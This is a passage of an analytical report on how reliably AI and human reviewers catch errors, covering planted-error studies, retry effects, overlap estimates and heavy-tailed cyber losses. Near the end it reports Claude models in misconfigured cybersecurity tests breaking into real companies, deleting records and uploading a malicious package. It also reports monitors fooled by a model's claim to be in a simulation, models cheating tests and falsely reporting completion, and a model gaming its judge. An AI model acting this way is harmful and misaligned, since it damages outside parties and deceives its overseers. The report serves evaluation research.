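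In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from GPT-5, with a second pass to remove false alarms. They measured recall by planting 90 mistakes in copies of five papers they had co-authored. The checker found 60% of the mistakes, ranging from 67% of those in mathematics to 54% of wrong cross-references. They measured precision, the share of complaints that are right, by reviewing 316 complaints about sixty published papers. They confirmed 263 (83%), and the other 53 were false, a little under one per paper.

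Precision cannot be converted directly into the false alarm rate, f, because f is based on rejected outputs rather than individual complaints. Bianchi and colleagues' checker found at least one mistake in 99.2% of 2,500 published papers, though most of the mistakes were minor. A team that rejected every paper with a complaint would reject nearly everything, and its f would be close to 1 even though five out of six complaints were right. Even when few complaints are false, f can be higher than the share of false complaints. Skepthical made 106 complaints about the fifteen clean astrophysics papers, and the panel judged only three clearly false. If each of those three had led to the rejection of a different paper, f would have been 0.2.

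The result also depends on how experimenters choose the errors. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, had two AI models plant errors that undermine a paper's main claims. They discarded the errors that the same model judged too easy or could find again in a fresh session. GPT-5 wrote 9,154 errors, and 632 survived these filters. On the final benchmark of 713 errors, GPT-5 did best, but it located 39.1% of them with ten guesses per paper and 19.2% with three. GPT-5 scored 60% in Bianchi and colleagues' test, on papers from the same field. Much of the gap probably comes from the filtering, which kept errors that a strong model had already missed. In the last filter, GPT-5 found 726 of its 1,358 remaining errors, or 53%.

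In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) studied how AI handles problems that nobody planted. They recruited 45 scientists to judge 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI models. The scientists judged 92% of the best human reviewer's criticisms correct, compared with 82% to 86% for the models and 79% for the worst human reviewer. One recurring AI error was reporting that a paper lacked something it contained. AI checkers can therefore report omissions that don't exist as well as overlook real ones.

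Kim and colleagues also turned the humans' validated criticisms into a benchmark. Twelve models each raised between 14% and 39% of them. This test is much harsher than one using planted errors, because reviewers differ in what they think is worth raising. One human reviewer typically made only about 26% of the points that another made about the same paper. The models could also make at most five criticisms. Raising the limit to fifteen increased GPT-5.4's recall from 27% to 42% with no loss of precision.

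Newer models probably catch more errors, but not in every comparison. In Litvak's test, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52 errors and the older Opus 4.6 caught 59, a difference small enough to be chance.

### Human checkers

The largest experiments on human checkers come from medical journals, which have planted errors in papers and sent them out for review. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect...*, ran a trial with 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*, using three papers that each contained nine major and five minor errors. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later critique of peer review, between 418 and 522 reviewers read each paper and found an average of 2.6 to 3 of the nine major errors, a recall of about 0.3.

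Reviewers did even worse in an earlier trial, reported in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998). Researchers planted eight weaknesses in a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who responded commented on an average of two. Neither hiding the authors' names nor requiring reviewers to sign their reports made a difference. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* describes another study with a fictitious manuscript, in which 68% of reviewers did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

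Checkers seem no better at catching natural errors. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers found only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. A reporting deficiency is usually something the authors left out, so people as well as AI seem to have trouble noticing omissions.

These figures are lower than the 60% to 80% that the best AI checkers achieve, but the tasks were different. Journal reviewers are usually unpaid, write a general opinion on a paper, and may stop listing faults once they have found enough to reject it. When its prompt asked for an ordinary referee report, Claude Code caught only 29% of the astrophysics errors, which is close to the human figure. People might also do much better with detailed instructions, though the evidence on training is discouraging. A review of ten studies by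 Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. Emails reminding reviewers to check the items on a reporting checklist probably had little or no effect. None of these studies tested a procedure as specific as comparing each entry in a table with the statute it cites, for which a recall of 0.8 is more believable.

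The journal trials did not use code or AI-written text either, so their detection rates are only a starting guess for a security engineer who reviews AI-drafted access rules. With the 70% recall assumed earlier, the engineer's L* was 277 hours. If the engineer caught only a third of the gaps, roughly the *BMJ* reviewers' rate, L* would fall to 130 hours.

### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Psychologists study this with search tasks, such as finding a letter T among L-shapes or a weapon in an X-rayed bag. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, report that making targets rare can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30–40%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target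 fell from 50% to 1%.

Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why. People became more willing to answer that nothing was there, while their ability to tell a target from its surroundings did not change consistently. Expertise did not reliably prevent the shift, and earlier studies had found the same pattern in radiologists and airport security officers. The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept confirming that most images contained no target. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the published average may be too high.

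If the effect carries over to documents, r falls as e falls. Suppose, using invented figures, that a better model cuts the researcher's e from 0.3 to 0.03, and that the researcher's recall drops from 0.8 to 0.6 because wrong tables are now rarer. The chance of a missed error falls from 6% to 1.2%, which is still a big improvement, but it would have fallen to 0.6% if recall had held steady. L* is about 630 hours instead of 1,250. A team that upgrades its model but keeps its old estimate of r would therefore accept work with twice the risk it expects.

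The size of the effect is uncertain for policy briefs, since reading a brief differs from scanning an image. Reviewers of briefs also seldom learn whether they were right, which might weaken the effect. But the concern applies to planted-error tests too, because a reviewer who finds nine major errors in one paper has good reason to keep looking, unlike someone checking the fortieth sound memo in a row.

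### Seeding errors to measure a team's own recall

Published figures vary so much with the model, the instructions and the type of error that a team is better off measuring its own checkers. It can run a small version of the same experiment, known as error seeding. Someone outside the review takes outputs that have already passed a careful check and plants in each one an error that would do real harm if missed. Some of the errors should be omissions. The altered outputs go into the normal queue, and the reviewers do not know which they are. The organiser logs the altered copies and removes them before anyone can use them. To estimate f, the team can also put carefully checked but unaltered outputs through the same queue and measure the share that reviewers reject.

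Suppose the reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted errors. The estimate of r is 0.8, but with so few errors the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.58 to 0.92. For the researcher's table, that puts L* between 48 and 208 hours. Sixty planted errors would narrow the interval to roughly ten percentage points either side of the estimate. A small test can still be enough to decide when the harm is clearly outside that range of L*. If a wrong deadline would do 500 hours of harm, the researcher should make the table by hand whether L* is 48 or 208.

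Seeding also gives an estimate of how many natural errors remain. If reviewers catch 80% of the planted errors and find 12 natural ones in the same documents, there were probably about 15 natural errors, so about three remain. This assumes that natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones. The estimate will be too low if the planted errors are obvious, or if AI training has favoured mistakes that reviewers tend to overlook.

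Airports already seed errors in live work. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes Threat Image Projection, a system that inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags. When a screener spots one, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training.

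Becker and colleagues tested whether such probes also make people better at the real task. In their first experiment, students searched 250 images for a T that appeared in only 10% of them. The students found more of the real targets when the experimenters mixed in extra images that contained a T, and false alarms stayed rare. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, people improved mainly at finding the kind that appeared more often in the probes. By analogy, planting wrong dates might make a reviewer better at catching wrong dates but no better at noticing a missing law. Reviewers may also catch a larger share of errors than usual during a seeding exercise, because the planted errors make errors more common.

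### Estimating missed errors from two reviewers' overlap

When planting errors is impractical, a team can ask two people to review the same document separately and compare the errors they find. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping.

Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 8 of the first reviewer's 12, or two-thirds. If the second reviewer is equally good at finding all the errors in the document, then the 10 on the second list are two-thirds of the total, which must be 15. Together the reviewers found 14 different errors (12 + 10 − 8), so about one remains. In general, if the reviewers find n₁ and n₂ errors with m in common, the estimated total is

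n₁n₂/m

The overlap also gives each reviewer's recall. The second reviewer's is 8/12, or 0.67, and the first reviewer's is 8/10, or 0.8.

With lists this short, the result depends heavily on one or two matches. If the reviewers had 7 errors in common instead of 8, the estimated total would be 17, with two remaining. The team also has to confirm each error before counting it, because a false alarm usually appears on only one list, which makes the overlap look smaller and the number of remaining errors look larger.

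The method assumes that the reviewers' catches are independent, meaning that an error one reviewer finds is no more likely than any other to be on the second reviewer's list. In practice, some errors are easy for everyone to find and others are hard for everyone. The easy ones appear on both lists, which increases the overlap, and the hard ones appear on neither. Suppose the document with 15 apparent errors is also missing five items that neither reviewer thought to look for. The lists would be the same, so the estimate would still be 15, with one error remaining. The true total would be 20, with six remaining, and the reviewers' recall would be 0.6 and 0.5 instead of 0.8 and 0.67.

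The data in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* show how large this bias can be, because the true total is known. On the astrophysics papers, Skepthical caught 125 of the 177 planted errors and Claude Code with the manual caught 108. The correlation that Zubeldia and colleagues report between the two implies that both caught the same 87 errors. The overlap formula then gives a total of 155, which would mean that both missed nine errors, but they actually missed 31.

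Comparing the two systems on one type of error at a time removes much of the bias. The same calculation then gives a total of 44.7 for numerical errors and 42 for citation errors, and the true total was 45 for each. Both systems were much better at numbers than at citations, so pooling the two types made their catches look more alike than they were within each type. A team with enough errors to count should therefore estimate each type separately, though this still won't reveal a type of error that neither reviewer can detect.

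The choice of reviewers matters too. Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper from different reviewers. About 21% of pairs made the same point when both reviewers were AI models, compared with 5% for a human and an AI and 3% for two humans. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the AI reviews were shorter. Two identical lists of four points would match in a quarter of pairs, but two identical lists of nine in only a ninth. Even so, the AI models came close to the maximum overlap possible for their short lists, while the human reviewers were far below theirs.

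Two AI reviewers that agree may share the same blind spots, in which case the overlap estimate of missed errors will be too low. A human and an AI are likely to make a better pair. Planting a few omissions before they start would show whether either reviewer notices them.

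## Why accepted AI work can be less reliable than recall suggests

Recall is the share of faulty outputs that a checker catches. Someone about to use an accepted output needs to know the probability that it is wrong, which also depends on how much of the work sent to the checker was faulty. Two teams with equally good checkers can therefore end up with accepted work that is mostly sound in one case and mostly wrong in the other.

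### The chance that an accepted output is wrong

A wrong output passes the check with probability 1 − r, and a sound one with probability 1 − f. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong is therefore

e(1 − r) / [e(1 − r) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

Suppose a checker catches 70% of faulty outputs and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones. If the AI is wrong on 30% of tasks, then out of 100 outputs, 9 of the 30 faulty ones and 63 of the 70 sound ones pass, so 12.5% of the 72 accepted outputs are faulty. If the AI is wrong on 90% of tasks, 27 of the 90 faulty outputs and 9 of the 10 sound ones pass, so 75% of the 36 accepted outputs are faulty.

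The check multiplies the ratio of wrong to sound outputs by (1 − r)/(1 − f), or one-third here. The ratio falls from 3:7 to 1:7 on the easier work and from 9:1 to 3:1 on the harder work, where wrong outputs still outnumber sound ones. To get the share of wrong outputs among accepted work down to 5%, the checker would need a recall of 89% on the easier work and 99.5% on the harder work.

Some real checkers are no better than this invented one. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic verifiers, cites an AI verifier that passed 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of maths problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. With an e of 0.9, 78% of the answers it accepted would be wrong. A stricter verifier, AceMath-7B-RM, passed only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. At the same e, 23% of the answers it accepted would be wrong. Researchers constructed the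 wrong answers in that test, so the 2% may be too low.

The share of accepted outputs that are wrong also gives a simpler version of the delegation rule. If a person does the task by hand after a rejection, and the checker accepts a share a of outputs, checked delegation is cheaper than working by hand when the share that are wrong is below

P/L + h − (G + V)/(aL)

The last term is small when harm is large. For the engineer's access rules, this version still gives a 2.3% threshold for human error.

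### Retrying until something passes

In the cases so far, a person takes over after the first rejection. With an e of 0.9 and the illustrative checker, this leaves 27 wrong outputs in use per hundred tasks. If the AI instead retries until an output passes, all hundred tasks end with an accepted output, and 75 of those outputs are wrong.

Retrying makes accepted work even less reliable when tasks differ in difficulty. Easy tasks tend to pass early, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, on which the AI is usually wrong. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, describe this with a mathematical model whose values come from the results of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, on programming problems. In their model, 58% of problems are easy and the AI solves them 87% of the time, while the other 42% are hard and it solves them 13% of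 the time. The checker catches 75% of wrong programs and never rejects a correct one.

The table applies these values to 1,000 problems, with a new attempt only after a rejection.

| Attempt | Problems still open | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Share of accepted programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 559 | 110 | 16% |
| 2 | 331 | 85 | 61 | 42% |
| 3 | 184 | 28 | 39 | 58% |
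| 4 | 117 | 16 | 25 | 62% |

Recall is 75% in every row, but the share of open problems that are hard rises from 42% at the first attempt to 83% at the second and 97% at the third.

Stroebl and colleagues then assign a penalty to false passes, which are wrong programs that the checker accepts. A correct program scores 1, giving up scores 0, and a false pass scores −c. If computing is free, another attempt is worthwhile only while the share of accepted programs that are wrong is below 1/(1 + c). When c is 4, this limit is 20%, so with the values in the table the first attempt is worthwhile but the second is not. When c is above about 5, even the first attempt has a negative score on average. In the earlier notation, a c of 4 means that L is five times B, the value of a sound result, because L includes the forfeited B as well as the penalty.

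They also tested the idea on real programs. Each language model wrote 200 programs for every problem in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. The benchmark's own tests served as the checker, and a much larger set of tests showed which passing programs were correct. One exercise asked for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the benchmark's tests for that exercise contained no decimals.

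Even when computing was free, the best number of attempts was finite and often very low. When the penalty for a false pass was four times the value of a correct program, the best number was at most five for all four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. When the penalty was high enough, it was zero. Many weaker models could not match GPT-4o's single-attempt success rate even with unlimited attempts, because the share of their passing programs that were correct was below that rate.

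False passes rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but much more gradually for Code Llama, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. Much of the gap between weak and strong models came from exercises with poor tests. These models are now very old, so the limit of five attempts isn't a good guide for current systems.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in mathematics. A newer small model, Qwen3-8B, answered each problem up to eight times, and a checker accepted any response whose final answer matched the reference. Mathematicians with PhDs then judged 300 accepted responses without knowing how many attempts each problem had needed. They found fault with 28% of the responses when one of the first two attempts had passed, 35% when the first pass came on the third or fourth attempt, and 49% when it came on the fifth to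 eighth. Many of the faulty responses were probably lucky guesses, with a matching answer but broken reasoning. With 100 responses in each group, the difference between 28% and 35% could be due to chance, but the rise to 49% is unlikely to be.

Two AI judges produced the same upward trend but much lower rates, 12% to 24% for one and 7% to 13% for the other. A team that relied on either judge to audit its accepted answers would have missed at least half the problem.

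The reasoning behind the experiment suggests that a pass after several rejected attempts is a warning sign. A checker with a recall of 0.8 passes one wrong answer in five, so it will pass about one in five attempts even at a task the AI can never do. A first pass on the fifth attempt is therefore weak evidence that the AI has solved the task.

### Spending computing on checks instead

If more attempts bring more false passes, a team could use the computing for more checking instead. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined how to divide a fixed budget between attempts and checking. One test compared a single call to an AI judge with a majority vote over nine calls, each to a judge picked at random from a pool of eight.

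On a set of maths problems, extra votes did not help the judges reject wrong answers. They accepted 50.7% of wrong answers with one call and 53.4% with nine, while their acceptance of correct answers rose from 93.1% to 95.5%. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so voting mostly repeated the mistake. On graduate-level science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less. Nine calls reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the share of questions answered correctly by 1.2 percentage points with four attempts per question and by 4.8 points with 64.

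Because the best split varied so much, Iyengar recommends running a small pilot on tasks with known answers and using the results to plan the rest. Plans made this way came within about 0.8 points of the best possible split. Every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model or the most judges, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. But the plans count a wrong answer and no answer as equally bad. If a wrong answer does more harm, a team should probably make fewer attempts and check more strictly than planned.

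### Stronger models and rarer discoveries

A better AI makes fewer errors, but a larger share of them may pass the check. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval and found that 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the benchmark's tests, while 31% of those by GPT-4o did. So the same tests had an r of 0.985 for Vicuna-7B and 0.69 for GPT-4o.

Suppose the weak model is wrong on 85% of tasks and the strong one on 13% (invented figures). Of 1,000 programs by the weak model, 150 are correct and 13 are wrong but pass the checker, so 8% of the accepted programs are wrong. The strong model produces 870 correct programs and 40 wrong ones that pass, so 4% of its accepted programs are wrong. The strong model's accepted work is more reliable, but three times as many of its wrong programs go into use because the checker accepts far more of its output.

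*Variation in Verification* (2025) found a similar effect with AI checkers. It paired 15 models that answered questions with 15 that checked the answers, and the answering model's ability strongly affected how many wrong answers the checkers caught. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easy to reject, while stronger models made fewer of these surface errors.

When a checker gives a score, adjusting the passing threshold for each AI model may fix part of the problem. For 16 of 19 scoring models in Iyengar's study, wrong answers from the stronger of two AI models passed a fixed threshold more often than the weaker model's. The pattern disappeared after Iyengar reset the threshold for each AI model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. This adjustment isn't possible with tests that only pass or fail a program.

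Searches for new findings also face what Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, call the contamination trap. As a search uses up the easy discoveries, sound new results become rarer, but the checker still passes the same share of invalid ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of an AI's proposed security weaknesses are invalid, and that the checker passes 2% of those and all of the valid ones. The team does not count valid proposals that repeat known weaknesses as findings. If 20% of all proposals are valid and new, about 5% of the accepted findings are wrong. If that share falls to 1%, half of them are wrong. This result comes from a mathematical model, not an experiment, but it gives a team reason to trust later findings less than earlier ones.

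### Why errors in alignment research may stay hidden

Much of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, can't be checked against a known right answer, as work in maths and programming eventually can. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) consider a plan in which AI agents take over more and more of this research, ending in an estimate of how likely the next model is to be scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. They assume that the agents are not sabotaging the work, but still expect reviewers to miss more errors than they would in human research, for five reasons.

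Developers train models on human ratings, which reward work that looks right. This training removes the kinds of error that raters notice and leaves the kinds they don't, so as the error rate e falls, recall r may fall too. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure this for reviewers of alignment research, but experiments with automatic checkers show something similar. Rao and colleagues replaced a fifth of the reference answers in a training set with a false answer, "0". At least one of the AI's attempts matched the false answer in 4.3% of cases when it had two attempts per problem, and in 28.1% when it had sixteen. *Checking the Checkers* describes a model trained to satisfy an AI that scored its reasoning. When researchers rephrased the model's responses, 43% of the improvement in its score vanished, which suggests that much of what it had learned was a style that scored well.

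A reviewer might miss a mistake that a human researcher would be unlikely to make, because they might not think to look for it. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. This example is plausible, but it doesn't show how often reviewers would miss such mistakes.

**Correlated outputs.** In a made-up example, ten papers each provide evidence that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being false, the chance is at least 5%. Someone who reviews the papers one at a time could approve each correctly and still be far too confident in the conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared errors to be more common among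 AI agents, because the agents share weights and training data. Evidence from simpler tasks supports this. In Iyengar's data, two models from different companies tended to fail on the same maths problems, with a correlation of 0.80 between their success rates. *Checking the Checkers* cites a finding that nine leading AI judges provide only about as much information as two independent ones.

AI agents can produce research faster than people can read it. If a team reviews ten times as many papers and has to hurry, so that its recall drops from 0.8 to, say, 0.6, it will miss twenty times as many errors. The drop in recall is invented for this example. Bowkis and colleagues do not estimate the effect of this pressure, though they argue that reviewers may face it.

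Future alignment methods might depend on concepts that humans don't have. Reviewers would then be unable to follow the arguments or find the errors in them, however long they spent. This is a prediction about systems much more capable than people, so no experiment on current models can settle it.

The figures that Bowkis and colleagues do cite measure how often models misbehave. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had completed the task in 29% of samples. These results are reasons to expect a high e on difficult work, but they provide little evidence about r. Bowkis and colleagues write that many such errors are currently fairly easy to catch. Their claim that reviewed AI research could contain more errors than equivalent human research is therefore a well-argued possibility, but measurements support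 only some parts of it. This possibility matters more in alignment than in most fields because alignment researchers often cannot rely on safe feedback to expose a mistake later.

### Better checkers, different checkers and proofs

AI checkers are improving along with the systems they check. In one set of tests, *Checking the Checkers* gave AI judges meaningless responses, such as a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them on average, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6%. However, larger judges were not reliably safer, and resisting such crude tricks doesn't show that a checker can find a subtle flaw in an argument. Whether r rises or falls depends on whether checkers improve faster than errors become harder to see. Current evidence does not settle this for alignment research.

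Different systems also make partly different mistakes, as Litvak's test showed. Nine judges gave only two effective votes, but that is still better than one. It is less clear how to combine the votes. Iyengar combined many weak checkers into one score and submitted the answer that scored highest. That answer was correct on 86–93% of the maths problems, compared with about 81% when AI judges chose the answer. On the science questions it was correct about 43% of the time, less than the 46–49% from a single judge call. *FUSE* (2026), which proposes a way to combine verifiers without labelled answers, notes that a verifier's strength can vary from one question to the next. A team with no known correct answers to compare against can't easily tell which verifier to trust.

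The best reply is that some tasks do not depend on a reader's judgement. A program that checks formal proofs has an r of 1, so none of the proofs it accepts are wrong, however often the AI fails. The team can therefore retry safely. If the AI proves a statement once in a hundred attempts and the program accepts every valid proof, the team needs about a hundred attempts on average and pays only for the computing. Someone still has to confirm that the statement is the one the team needed to prove.

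Software tests offer weaker protection, especially if an AI writes them. *Verification Trap* (2026) studied coding tasks with a false premise, which the AI verifier's tests could share. Increasing the number of tests from five to thirty barely changed how often the system selected a wrong program on one benchmark, and reduced that rate by about 2.6 percentage points on another. Tests help most when their source does not share the assumptions behind the work.

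Proofs and tests also cover only part of alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues agree that tasks such as proving a theorem or coding an experiment have clear criteria for success. But an agent that tests a model for dangerous behaviour also has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret what the model does. Its code may pass every test even if the experiment measures the wrong thing.

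### Measuring recall on accepted work

A planted-error test measures recall on errors that the organiser chose. The errors in accepted work remain after training, repeated attempts and review, and may be much harder to find. To measure recall on these errors, a team has to take a random sample of the outputs it accepted and re-examine them more thoroughly, preferably by a different method, such as rerunning the analysis or going back to the original sources.

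Suppose reviewers have examined 400 AI outputs. They rejected 100, of which 90 were wrong, and accepted 300. An auditor re-examines 30 of the accepted outputs and finds three wrong. If the sample is typical, 10% of the accepted outputs are wrong, or about 30. The reviewers would then have caught 90 of about 120 wrong outputs, a recall of 0.75. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval for the share of accepted outputs that are wrong runs from about 4% to 26%, which puts recall between 0.54 and 0.90. The team can also compare the 10% with P/L + h without estimating e, r and f.

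The auditor can miss errors too, so the true share may be higher. An audit by another AI judge may be especially misleading, since the judges in Rao and colleagues' experiment gave low estimates. The team should also repeat the audit when it changes the model that produces the work.

The team needs a record of rejected attempts as well as final outputs. Without that record, a draft that passed on the first attempt looks the same as one that passed after six rejections. The team should also take a separate sample of work that needed several attempts, because an average over all accepted outputs will mostly reflect the easy tasks.

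## How large the harm is, and how to decide when it is unknown

V and P usually rise together, because longer documents take longer to write and to check. The harm from a missed error, L, depends on what the work controls. A network setting takes little work, but it can determine whether a dangerous experiment stays inside the test machine.

### The misconfigured cybersecurity tests

Before releasing a model, AI developers test how well it can attack computer systems. In one common test, the capture-the-flag challenge, the model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden text. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during such tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

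In four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In the other two incidents, an internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 each broke into outside systems.

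Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) lists checks that might have prevented the first three incidents. One was to validate every internet access path before the tests began, but the post gives no cost for it. The post also suggests that Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. That explanation would presumably take a few sentences.

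People made this error, so the case is not evidence about AI error rates. It does show that a small piece of work can do harm far out of proportion to its length, and that human checks can fail. CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that Irregular, the company that built the tests, normally confirms that a fictional target does not share its name with a real company. In this case it missed the match.

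The harm is hard to price even afterwards, and Anthropic describes it in terms of systems and records rather than money. The response alone was large. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test runs and found that the search had missed some transcripts. It then screened about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review 9.2 million of them.

The same error can also do very different amounts of harm. The internal research model stopped its attack when it realised the target was real. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the transcript, it usually kept attacking, so it may have stopped by luck. In a simulated version of a misconfigured test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. An estimate of L for an open internet connection can therefore go out of date when the model changes.

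### Why averages mislead

Suppose that 99% of errors cause one hour of harm and 1% cause 10,000 hours (invented figures). The median harm is one hour, but the mean is about 101. A team that records fifty errors has a 60% chance of seeing no large one, and would then calculate the average harm as one hour.

Now suppose the checker catches 90% of the small errors and 50% of the large ones. The harm that escapes is about 50 hours per error made, because half of the large errors escape and they account for nearly all the harm. Using averages would understate this. Average recall is 89.6%, because nearly all errors are small, and multiplying the 10.4% of errors that escape by the average cost of 101 hours gives only 10.5 hours per error made.

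Harm-weighted recall is the share of total harm that the checker prevents by catching errors. If errors of type i make up a share pᵢ of all errors, cost Lᵢ each and have recall rᵢ, it is

(p₁r₁L₁ + p₂r₂L₂ + …) / (p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …)

In the example, harm-weighted recall is 50.4%. Multiplying the remaining 49.6% by the mean harm of 101 hours gives the correct figure of 50 hours.

The delegation rule can still use ordinary recall if L is the average harm of the errors the check misses. Here that average is 482 hours, compared with 101 hours for all errors, because the check removes mostly small ones. If the table of reporting duties had errors like these and the researcher's other figures were unchanged, the break-even harm, L*, would be about 162 hours. Delegation would not be justified, because the average missed error does almost three times that much harm. Using the 101-hour average for L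 would make delegation seem justified.

Harm-weighted recall also changes which improvements are worth making. Catching every small error would raise average recall from 89.6% to 99.5% but save an average of only a tenth of an hour per error. Raising recall on large errors from 50% to 60% would barely change average recall but save an average of ten hours per error. A team that plants errors to test its reviewers should therefore include enough large ones to measure recall on them separately. If it planted twenty errors in their natural proportions, there would be an 82% chance that none was large.

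Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the break-ins. Monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run caught all of them except the PyPI attack, which they missed because they accepted Mythos 5's claim to be working in a simulation. Counting incidents doesn't show how serious that failure is. In July, Anthropic rated the impact of the Opus 4.7 attacks as the most serious, so recall weighted by harm might be higher than recall by incident count. But a monitor that accepts such claims could miss much worse incidents.

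### How unevenly cyber losses fall

Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) covers losses from publicly reported cyber incidents between 2015 and 2024. The median loss was $603,000 and the mean was $14 million, 23 times as much. One loss in twenty exceeded $32 million. The spread was wider at large companies. The 95th percentile was about 25 times the median among firms with less than $100 million in annual revenue, and 121 times among those with more than $10 billion.

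Insurance claims show a similar contrast. In NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), 0.7% of claims from firms with less than $2 billion in revenue reached $5 million, compared with 24% from larger firms. The IMF puts most reported direct losses at around $0.5 million and extreme losses at $2.5 billion or more.

These are losses from incidents, and most mistakes in delegated work never cause one. Estimating L for a gap in a company's access rules therefore means multiplying the average loss by the chance that the gap leads to an incident. If that chance is 1% (an invented figure), Cyentia's mean gives an L of $140,000. Using the median by mistake would give about $6,000. Cyentia's figures also mostly leave out indirect costs, and small incidents are probably less likely to become public.

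The largest losses may be so large that the mean is unreliable. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024, and found more than 150 incidents that affected several organisations at once. They measured the size of an incident by the number of organisations that claimed, adjusted for the number of claims in the data from each year. Incidents ten times as large were about 5.5 times as rare.

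If harm is proportional to size, each tenfold increase in size makes an event ten times as harmful but only 5.5 times as rare. Each step up the scale then adds about 1.8 times as much expected harm as the one before, and the total grows without limit unless something caps the size of events. This pattern is a power law, in which the chance of a loss greater than x falls in proportion to

1/x^α

The mean is infinite when the tail index α is 1 or less. Henderson and colleagues' result corresponds to an α of 0.74.

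Other researchers have found similar values. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (2008) put the index at about 0.7 for the number of personal identities lost per incident. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found that financial losses from 2008 to 2020 mostly followed infinite-mean distributions across business sectors. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) cites two more studies with values between 0.6 and 0.7.

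The evidence for an infinite mean is weak. Two curves with finite means fitted Henderson and colleagues' data slightly better than the power law, though the difference could easily be chance. One was the log-normal, which *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) recommends for cyber losses while acknowledging that it understates the extreme tail. A log-normal curve drawn through Cyentia's median and 95th percentile has a mean of about $11 million, somewhat below the $14 million Cyentia reports. Extrapolation is also very uncertain. Henderson and colleagues expect an event 100 times the size of the largest in their data about once in 206 years, but the standard deviation of that estimate is 621 years.

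### Small chances over many tasks

If each task has a 1% chance of a missed error, a team will probably get through any one task safely. Over 300 independent tasks, the chance of at least one missed error is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰

or 95%. To keep it below 5%, the team would have to reduce the chance per task to about one in 5,850.

Expected cost already accounts for volume, since 300 tasks lead to three missed errors on average, with an expected cost of 3L. If each error wastes an hour, the team can ignore them. Volume matters more when a few errors are very large. With the invented harms and recall above, 4.8% of missed errors are large, so the chance of at least one large missed error is about 13% over 300 tasks and 91% over 5,000. A team could easily finish its first 300 tasks, find a few trivial mistakes and conclude that errors do little harm.

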